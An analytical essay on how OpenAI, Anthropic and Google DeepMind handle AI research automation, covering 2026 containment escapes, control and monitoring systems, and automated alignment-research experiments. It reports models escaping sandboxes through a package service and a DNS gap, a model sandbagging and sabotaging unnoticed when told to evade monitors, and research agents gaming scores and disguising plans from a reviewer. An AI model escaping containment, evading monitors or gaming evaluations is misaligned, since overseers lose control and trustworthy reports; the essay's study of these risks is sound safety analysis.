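OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. The pauses give some idea of what a halt would involve, though neither was a response to the self-improvement threshold.

The first followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. It wrote files to an internal service for managing software packages, which let agents that were supposed to be isolated leave messages for one another. The models also reached the internet through that service and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

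In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, while allowing the rest to continue.

By August 18, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities as the main reasons, and adds that rapid progress in the company's internal research had made the work more urgent. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.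 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI's halt clause for cybersecurity has almost the same wording as the one for self-improvement, so its handling of Astra is the best available evidence of how it would apply either. The company restarted its large training run on August 28. By the time it officially rated Astra Critical on September 1, it had strengthened its safeguards and was holding back only some smaller experimental runs. When it issued the rating, it also judged the model's safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

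OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion instead of waiting until it was sure. But in practice, "halt further development" meant stopping individual pieces of work until each met the new requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. A company at a self-improvement threshold could similarly let its models work on safety while capability research waits. This would be a practical way to get the models' help with less danger, provided the company could tell the two kinds of work apart and had reason to trust the models with safety research.

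The second pause began on September 20. An agent training on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

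In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September, they took about two and a half hours. That incident was fairly harmless because it involved an agent asking a chatbot for help, but the same delay might have been far too long if a model had been trying to copy itself out.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which would have been a modest delay in 2024. At the pace OpenAI uses to define Critical self-improvement, with a new generation of models every four weeks, the company would have lost almost a whole generation of progress. The more AI speeds up research, the more progress a developer gives up with each day of a pause, so pausing is likely to be hardest to justify commercially when the developer is supposed to do it.

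Anthropic did not see a need to follow OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping.

### OpenAI's November controls

In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, went further and divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards.

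In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier models now train without an internet connection. They work in restricted environments on virtual machines, and another barrier separates the whole computing cluster from the internet. OpenAI monitors all the models' reasoning, and its central system, Control Room, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if a researcher has not built a stop function into the experiment. The models' output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

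Control Room fixes only part of what went wrong in September. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so the system doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding whether an alert is serious.

The review before internal deployment matters most for AI research automation. Once a model passes, staff can use it in their ordinary work, where it may have access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes internal deployment as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model is aligned and whether people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of its staff's real coding work. It also tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions.

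These controls apply to frontier models whether or not they have reached a self-improvement level. That makes them more useful than the older halt clause in one respect, because OpenAI doesn't first have to decide whether AI has automated its research. But they do not limit the pace of research. A model that passed every review could make AI progress five times as fast, and only the halt clause would require OpenAI to stop.

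### Safeguards that rely on AI

Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all its critical AI development and has AI analyse the logs. The AI would look for security threats, training that departs from the company's published principles for Claude, and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including employees and AI systems. People could not read logs on this scale. But if Claude both does the research and reads the logs, the safeguard would depend on Claude to monitor itself.

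Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its industry column, where it warns that AI systems at this level might produce much of the evidence behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. It says developers should therefore carefully consider whether that evidence is suspect. But Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry column unilaterally, and its own plans include the AI-analysed logs.

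OpenAI relies on AI in similar ways. Simple detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to more sophisticated automated investigators, which can alert staff. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company expects models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Its strongest models already attack its containment to find weaknesses.

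Some of these uses require less trust than others. If a model finds a hole in the containment, engineers can verify the finding without trusting the model. If it finds nothing, either the containment is sound or the model has missed something, perhaps deliberately. Logs are useful even if the analyst is unreliable, because people or a different model can re-examine them later, as long as the AI systems can't alter them. The danger is greatest when a developer assumes a system is safe because an AI reported no problems.

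OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. However, OpenAI had told the model to hide, and in other tests Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security restrictions. The results therefore show that monitoring would be less reliable against a model of this ability if it tried to deceive people, but they don't show that Astra would do so without being told to.

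### Limits on outside users

Most of these obligations concern a developer's own staff and models, but outsiders can use a released model for AI research too. In 2026 Anthropic introduced safeguards on outsiders' use of its model Claude Fable 5 for frontier model development, and changed them within days.

Safeguards like these are hard to restrict to capability research, because alignment research involves much the same work. A filter strict enough to stop someone building a more capable competitor would probably also stop some outside alignment research. Anthropic's own alignment researchers would still have the model, so outside researchers, who are best placed to check Anthropic's claims independently, would have weaker tools than the people making those claims.

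One solution could be to give approved alignment researchers more access. Anthropic already exempts trusted users from some of its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI gives vetted cybersecurity and life science specialists access to abilities it withholds from the public. Ideally, someone other than the developer would choose the researchers, since a company might be slow to approve its critics.

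### The minimum that independent researchers proposed

In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues proposed four safeguards for companies whose AI systems significantly automate or accelerate AI development. This condition is much easier to meet than the current danger thresholds. Anthropic arguably already meets it, since Claude writes most of the code there.

One recommendation is that developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even as AI takes over the work. Google DeepMind's safety cases and OpenAI's proposed documentation for training runs would both help. Neither company has promised the difficult part, which is that its staff will understand the process well enough to notice errors in the parts AI produces.

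They also wanted tools to detect AI agents seriously misusing a company's computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. OpenAI now does more than they asked, at least on paper, because it monitors all its frontier models in research and can stop them quickly. Anthropic's logs would serve the same purpose once they cover everything. Google DeepMind lists monitoring only as one of the measures it may use.

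Their third proposal was that developers quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from automated research. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model past a threshold poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not brought under control. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis would be reasonable at today's pace, but at OpenAI's Critical pace a whole generation of models would take less time than that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers models in internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

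Finally, Clymer and colleagues wanted security strong enough to stop insiders and outsiders from stealing critical AI software once AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic capabilities. All three developers agree that a model able to do this would need exceptional protection, but none has unconditionally promised to have it in time. Google DeepMind can limit its security to the level its competitors provide, Anthropic has committed to research on the problem, and OpenAI's promise depends on a Critical standard that it can write after the model exists.

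## What safety work the developers expect AI to do

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI to guard other AI, or plan to. All three developers also expect AI to do some of the research that leads to new safeguards, but some depend on it more than others.

Developers rely on AI least when they use it as a tool. Human researchers plan each study and interpret the results, while AI writes code, prepares data or reads transcripts. Developers rely on AI more when they delegate whole experiments to it. People still choose the problem and decide how to measure success, but AI proposes methods, runs the tests and writes a report for people to check. Developers rely on AI most when it directs its own research, which means it also decides what to study and judges whether the results are good enough to act on.

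People have fewer chances to catch mistakes as they rely more on AI. A researcher who analyses an experiment's data may notice that something is wrong with the code. Someone who reads only a report probably won't, and someone who lets AI judge the results may never read the report.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's fullest statement is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), which sets out how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at most non-physical tasks. Shah and Farquhar still recommended it as the best account of their team's overall vision in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

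Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's. They would automate alignment research where feasible, but as "a way to accelerate alignment research, rather than as the primary aim". In the near term they expect AI to be a tool that speeds up individual tasks, such as implementing experiments, creating datasets and building the models that score outputs during training.

The developers expect to rely on AI much more if AI research starts to speed itself up. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same hardware, who then make the software more efficient still. Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model in which software efficiency *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β), where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas get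 harder to find.

The outcome depends on the ratio λ/β, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If the ratio is above 1, each doubling of efficiency leads to more than one further doubling, and progress keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. The median estimates for four other areas, including computer vision, are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes its predicted progress too fast, and growth in computing power, which makes it too slow.

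This evidence doesn't settle whether AI progress would keep accelerating, but Shah and colleagues find such acceleration plausible enough to plan for. They conclude that if it happened, AI would have to speed up safety work too.

The developers expect that if anyone ever develops superintelligence, automated researchers may already have made human researchers obsolete. Safety would then depend on AI doing self-directed research, or something very close to it. Each generation of aligned AI would align the next better than people could, a process the developers call bootstrapping.

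Bootstrapping works only if the model doing the research is itself aligned. Google DeepMind's second line of defence against misaligned models is to monitor them and limit what they can access. According to Shah and colleagues, this might stop such a model from causing severe harm, but it can't make the model try its best to align its successor. The plan therefore calls for modest help from AI now and a great deal of trust in it later. Shah and colleagues leave much of how to get from one to the other to future work, including how to direct more AI effort towards safety if automation mainly benefits capability research.

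### OpenAI

OpenAI depends on AI more openly. In 2023 it set out to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work on alignment among other things. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," the company wrote. The change from the 2023 goal is significant because a general AI researcher probably can't avoid the danger thresholds that a specialised alignment researcher might have stayed clear of.

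OpenAI says the 2028 system would work under human supervision. Fortune (2026) wrote that it could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Choosing the questions is part of self-directed research, but OpenAI may still intend people to judge the answers.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among the company's top priorities. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but has chosen not to prioritise this because automated alignment research is more urgent. Pachocki also thinks that, without help from more powerful AI, people are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise, which would help predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. OpenAI is therefore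 counting on AI for some of the hardest parts of the alignment problem as well as the routine ones.

Pachocki wants increasingly automated research to build safety cases for more capable systems. This could mean that AI runs tests and people assess the results. It could also mean that AI produces most of the argument that the next model is safe, which would put people in a much weaker position.

At present OpenAI is somewhere between using AI as a tool and delegating experiments to it. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. These figures measure how long agents run, not how much they achieve. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning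 made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI hopes to go from this stage to an automated researcher in about 18 months.

OpenAI doesn't claim this guarantees safety, and wrote that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

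### Anthropic

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, has updated the 2022 argument in a personal essay, *Alignment is not solved*. Leike argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough that they trust it to do the research well. If people could in principle work out how to align superintelligence, he argues, such a model could too. Leike thinks people would be able to check a human-level model's work because alignment research is their own field. The plan begins with people delegating experiments to AI and ends with AI doing research that nobody at Anthropic could do.

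Claude already writes almost all the research code for Anthropic's alignment team, runs standard training and evaluation jobs mostly by itself, and reads most of the transcripts. It also audits other models by testing whether they misbehave in tempting situations. In an informal poll around the end of 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That suggests they found AI very useful but still valued most of their staff more.

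Anthropic is more tentative than Leike. In August 2026 it wrote that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, the company "might" want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals with target dates, includes operational safety work done by AI. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates attacks on its products with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks. By the same date, it aims to have AI analyse logs of its own AI development. These systems would decide for themselves which patterns look suspicious, so in some respects they would be more independent than research agents.

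Anthropic's public roadmap doesn't include a goal for automated alignment research. In October 2026 Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, which had included checking its training data against the principles it publishes for Claude. A review of a representative sample of the data had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. Anthropic said it was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and for now it promises only to keep the published principles up to date.

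In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that from early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The company has set dates for its goals on security, misuse detection and policy proposals, including one on how governments could control the pace of AI development. But it has no public deadline for the alignment research it would most need if automation arrived on that schedule.

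### How much reliance would cross a danger threshold

The more a developer relies on AI for safety work, the closer it generally gets to the thresholds in its own policy, but those thresholds don't correspond exactly to the three degrees of reliance.

| Use of AI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a tool | Crossed only if AI progress substantially accelerates | Crossed only if progress doubles and seems likely to accelerate further | High, if it helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would |
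| For delegated experiments | Same as for a tool | Same as for a tool | Probably High, if every researcher can use it |
| For self-directed research | Automation level, if it could also replace any capability team at about the same cost | Crossed, if it could replace all research staff within five times the cost | Critical, if it fully automates AI research |

A developer could get a lot of help from delegating experiments to AI agents without meeting Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's substitution tests, because people would still do an essential part of the research. But it could meet a speed test if the same agents also ran capability experiments and progress sped up enough.

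It is much harder to stay below the thresholds with an AI that directs its own safety research, because the same skills would serve capability research. OpenAI's planned AI researcher is meant to do both kinds of research. If it could not work without human supervision, it might fall just short of fully automating research, but any improvement that removed that need would take it to the Critical threshold.

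Delegated experiments therefore offer the best chance of getting substantial help early, and they are also what researchers have tested most thoroughly.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details of Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which a weak model supervised a stronger one to represent people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The weak teacher, a small language model, judged which of two chat replies was better. The student, a newer model about eight times as large, had to learn from the teacher's labels, which were often wrong.

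The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reached 75% would have recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate environments, sharing findings on a forum and exchanging code. Anthropic reports that the agents scored 97%, compared with 23% for the human researchers, at a cost of $22 per agent-hour.

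The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, which is about 112 hours in total if they worked eight-hour days, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent their own methods. The result is better evidence that agents are cheap and easy to run in large numbers than that they are better researchers per hour. But a developer that can buy competent work this cheaply may not care much whether the agents are better per hour.

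Besides the problem and the score, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely defined direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress.

The methods generalized only partly. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it depended on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. Wen and colleagues tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly, and they hadn't tried the obvious alternatives, so the method may still work at that scale.

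The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could ignore the teacher. In the coding task, they wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. Agents also retrained models with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Some extracted the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

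The researchers patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting how often the agents could submit answers helped only when the cap was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues concluded that future studies should test the agents' ideas on completely new data.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed this advice and covered more of what alignment teams do. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and leaks of private information. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, each of which got about half an hour on one processor.

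The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate AI monitor had to approve their code before each run. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

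For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, after spending up to eight hours on them. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost just under $1,000 in fees, plus the hardware.

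Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. For deception, Anthropic highlighted a result of 85% for Claude and 20% for people, but the human figure averages six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

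For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved scores on a benchmark that no agent had worked on. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly all of them showed up in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents new scenarios and talks to the model over several turns.

Anthropic's summary adds that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, which is too strong. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capabilities were unchanged.

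They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it had made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result. Stricter controls seem to have helped, although the monitor might have missed cheating that left no trace in the agents' reasoning.

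The study also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the runs with human ideas did no better. This suggests that current agents can choose their own methods within a well-defined problem. However, people had decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them, and when the researchers used only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

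### Claude trains a stronger Claude

In these experiments a strong model improved much weaker ones, but the developers ultimately want AI to align its successors. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

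This is impressive, but some of the gain may not extend beyond the audit, because Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit score that the researchers used to judge it. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the general capability index that the researchers used. The experiment therefore shows that a model can help align a slightly stronger one, but it provides very little evidence about whether a model can help align a far stronger one.

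Anthropic has also compared AI with people at red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Between April and September 2026, it paid outsiders to look for ways around its filters against biological weapons. Its automated system then attempted the same eight questions on three generations of filter. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. The system needed one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists October 6 as the date the company met this red-teaming goal, almost three months early.

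### Research without a score

These results are a strong reason to delegate experiments that have a clear score to AI agents. The agents were cheap, tried far more ideas than people could, and often found something better. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is now moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. People would spend less time on experiments and more on deciding what the agents should optimise.

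But designing a good evaluation is itself a research task without a clear score. Someone has to check whether a benchmark for deception really measures deception, and the agents' tricks show how easily a capable optimiser exploits any gap between the two. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures have no benchmark because they are rare or have only just appeared in the most capable models. Others may emerge only after an agent has worked for days, so every test would be slow and expensive. The agents owed much of their success to trying hundreds of ideas quickly, and slow tests would remove much of that advantage.

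Leike calls tasks like these "fuzzy" and admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard ones in 2025, although much of its research that year went into supervising them. Leike argues that researchers can work around many of them. They can write a scoring guide and refine it until it is difficult to cheat, or let agents try many things, keep the most interesting findings and ask for repeated replications. Leike also estimates that decisions based on research taste take up very little of the alignment team's time, so automating everything else would still free people to do much more.

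That last point is weaker than it looks, because the time spent on a decision is a poor guide to its importance. Researchers can choose the wrong problem as quickly as the right one. Replication can expose a lucky result, but if every copy of a model makes the same error of judgement, repeating the experiment will only seem to confirm their mistaken conclusion.

A reader commenting on Leike's essay develops this objection, arguing that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Research by one model, or a few similar ones, would lose that protection. All research also involves small judgements, such as what to plot or which odd pattern to mention, so reviewers can't check the fuzzy part separately.

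The experiments partly support this worry. Of the methods that agents proposed to reduce flattery, 98% used the same published technique, and the agents in the earlier study also converged on similar approaches when left alone. This suggests that a hundred agents provide much less than a hundred independent opinions, although agents can share a method without sharing an error. Giving the agents different starting points reduced the convergence, so developers can create some diversity deliberately. Using models from different companies might add more, though those models learn from much of the same text.

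Wen and colleagues suggest a more ambitious solution, which is for agents to look for a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models. Progress on that problem can be scored. If agents found such a method, people could use it to teach AI good judgement on tasks that nobody can score reliably. The agents' methods would first have to work on production models, though, and the one that Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 made no measurable difference.

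## The argument for using a capability the policies warn about

A company could accept that AI agents do useful safety work and still decide that automating AI research is too dangerous. None of the three developers has published a complete argument for going ahead. The pieces are spread across their policies, plans and essays, and together they come to something like this:

1. AI research automation is coming whether or not any one developer abstains from it.
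2. Automation can speed up safety research at least as much as it brings danger nearer.
3. For some period, models will be useful for safety research and still safe enough to use.
4. The developer can tell when it is crossing into danger, and will then apply safeguards that are good enough.

Therefore, a careful developer should automate AI research and direct it to safety.

The argument needs premise 1 because, if a developer could prevent the danger by not automating research, abstaining would usually be safer than automating and relying on safeguards. Premise 1 also affects how much safety progress the developer needs under premise 2. If dangerous systems would arrive at about the same time without the developer, it adds little danger, and even modest progress in safety research might justify its work. If the developer makes those systems arrive much sooner, the progress has to be much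 greater.

A developer could accept all four premises and still use its automated researchers mainly to build stronger models, so it would need to commit separately to using them for safety. OpenAI made this kind of commitment in 2023, when it pledged 20% of its computing power to safety. None of the three current safety frameworks reserves a share of automated research for safety.

### What each developer says and leaves out

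Anthropic comes closest to stating premise 1. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described humanity's encounter with powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In June, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, "is not inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These statements are compatible, because powerful AI could be inevitable even if fully automated research isn't. But premise 1 would then be least secure for full automation, which is the most dangerous degree.

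Anthropic makes a conditional version of this argument in its policy. It says that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the more careful ones would lose their "ability to do safety research". The company adds that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic doesn't explain how a pause would cause a company to lose that ability. One possible reason is that alignment researchers need up-to-date models to study. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compares alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A developer that fell years behind might have only similarly outdated models to study, or might run out of money. But a developer that pauses keeps the models it already has, and Amodei calls today's models "an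 almost endless gold mine of insight". Its researchers would still have plenty to study after a pause of a few months.

OpenAI relies on premise 1 less openly. Leike, then at OpenAI, stated it in 2022 when he predicted that machine learning research would be automated anyway. OpenAI's current framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, which makes sense only if some competitors might not hold back. Google DeepMind mostly leaves the premise out. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that speeds up its own development because they find that acceleration plausible, and they don't argue that abstaining would be futile.

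No developer asserts premise 2. OpenAI expects an automated researcher to work on alignment but says it can't assume alignment will keep pace. Google DeepMind's researchers leave open what to do if automation mainly benefits capability research. Amodei comes close to denying premise 2 at the current pace when he warns that recursive self-improvement, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

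All three companies' longer-term plans depend on premise 3. Leike's plan at Anthropic requires a model that people can trust to do alignment research as well as humans can, and Google DeepMind's bootstrapping has to start from an aligned model. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that even the weakest useful model might be too dangerous to use.

Premise 4 is implicit in having thresholds, since there is little point in defining a threshold that nobody could recognise. However, Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or what safeguards the model will need, and that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

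| Premise | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automation is coming anyway | Mostly left out | Implied now, stated by a team leader in 2022 | Implied in the policy, nearly stated by the chief executive |
| 2. Safety research gains at least as much | Left open | Not claimed | Not claimed, and doubted by the chief executive at the current pace |
| 3. Models can be useful and safe enough | Implied | Implied, with an admission that it might be false | Implied |
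| 4. The developer can tell, and will act | Implied | Implied | Implied, without a guarantee |

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic tries to act on premise 1 without giving up on restraint mainly by making commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead, and to match its competitors' precautions if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it moved away from unconditional promises because of a "collective action problem", in which the level of risk depends on what several developers do.

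Anthropic's promise to wait when it is in the lead will probably seldom apply, because it requires "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a competitor is three months behind, it will "soon" have such a model on almost any reading, and Anthropic doesn't have to wait.

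The promise to match competitors has a different weakness. If two companies adopt it and neither can yet make a strong safety argument, neither has to delay, because the promise requires a company to delay only if it has evidence that the other is already safe. If both had strong safeguards, the same promise would help keep those safeguards in place. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which mutual caution and mutual carelessness are both stable. The companies can get from carelessness to caution only if one goes first or they agree to move together.

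Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions hold. Outside evaluators working inside every company could help. Anthropic also makes a smaller promise that is easier to trigger. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

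The policy also requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, and why. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justify continuing partly because others pose much of that risk anyway. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also describe any benefits of continuing, including its ability to contribute to safety research.

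This is more disclosure than the argument usually gets, and Anthropic has to acknowledge a high absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. Anthropic must also analyse the benefits of advancing the frontier, but nothing on the list specifically requires it to estimate how much its advances speed up everyone else's. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the risk from competitors is independent of Anthropic.

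### Is automation coming anyway?

Research automation would probably continue even if one developer abstained. All the leading companies are already doing it, and none is far ahead of the others. It is also hard to separate from ordinary progress, because the agents that write code for customers can write code for AI research. A company that wanted to abstain would have to stop improving some of its main products, or forbid its own researchers to use them.

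Governments have strong reasons to continue too. In January, Amodei argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries would continue, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a way to enforce a halt. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and nobody has seriously tried to reach an agreement to stop or slow. People who admit they are unsure how hard alignment will be should probably be unsure about this prediction as well.

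When OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, Anthropic saw no need to follow. This is a little evidence for premise 1, but it is awkward for Anthropic, which was the competitor that carried on.

Premise 1 also supports the argument less than it seems to, because it is about whether automation will happen, while the argument depends on when. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. If so, a developer whose participation brings those capabilities forward by six months has used up a quarter to a half of that extra time. It can't excuse this on the grounds that the capabilities would have arrived eventually.

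Critics think Anthropic's participation speeds up the race a great deal. On November 18 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes. Karpf attributes the race to market incentives, which regulation could change.

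The objection is strongest when applied to all the companies at once. Anthropic can say that OpenAI and Google would continue automating AI research without it, and each of them can say the same about the other two. All three statements may be true, but together they don't show that automation would arrive just as soon if none of the three pursued it. Each company is part of the pressure that the others cite. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

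In the November essay, Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" but argues that Anthropic still makes the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. The main mechanism is what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy responsible practices. For example, Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

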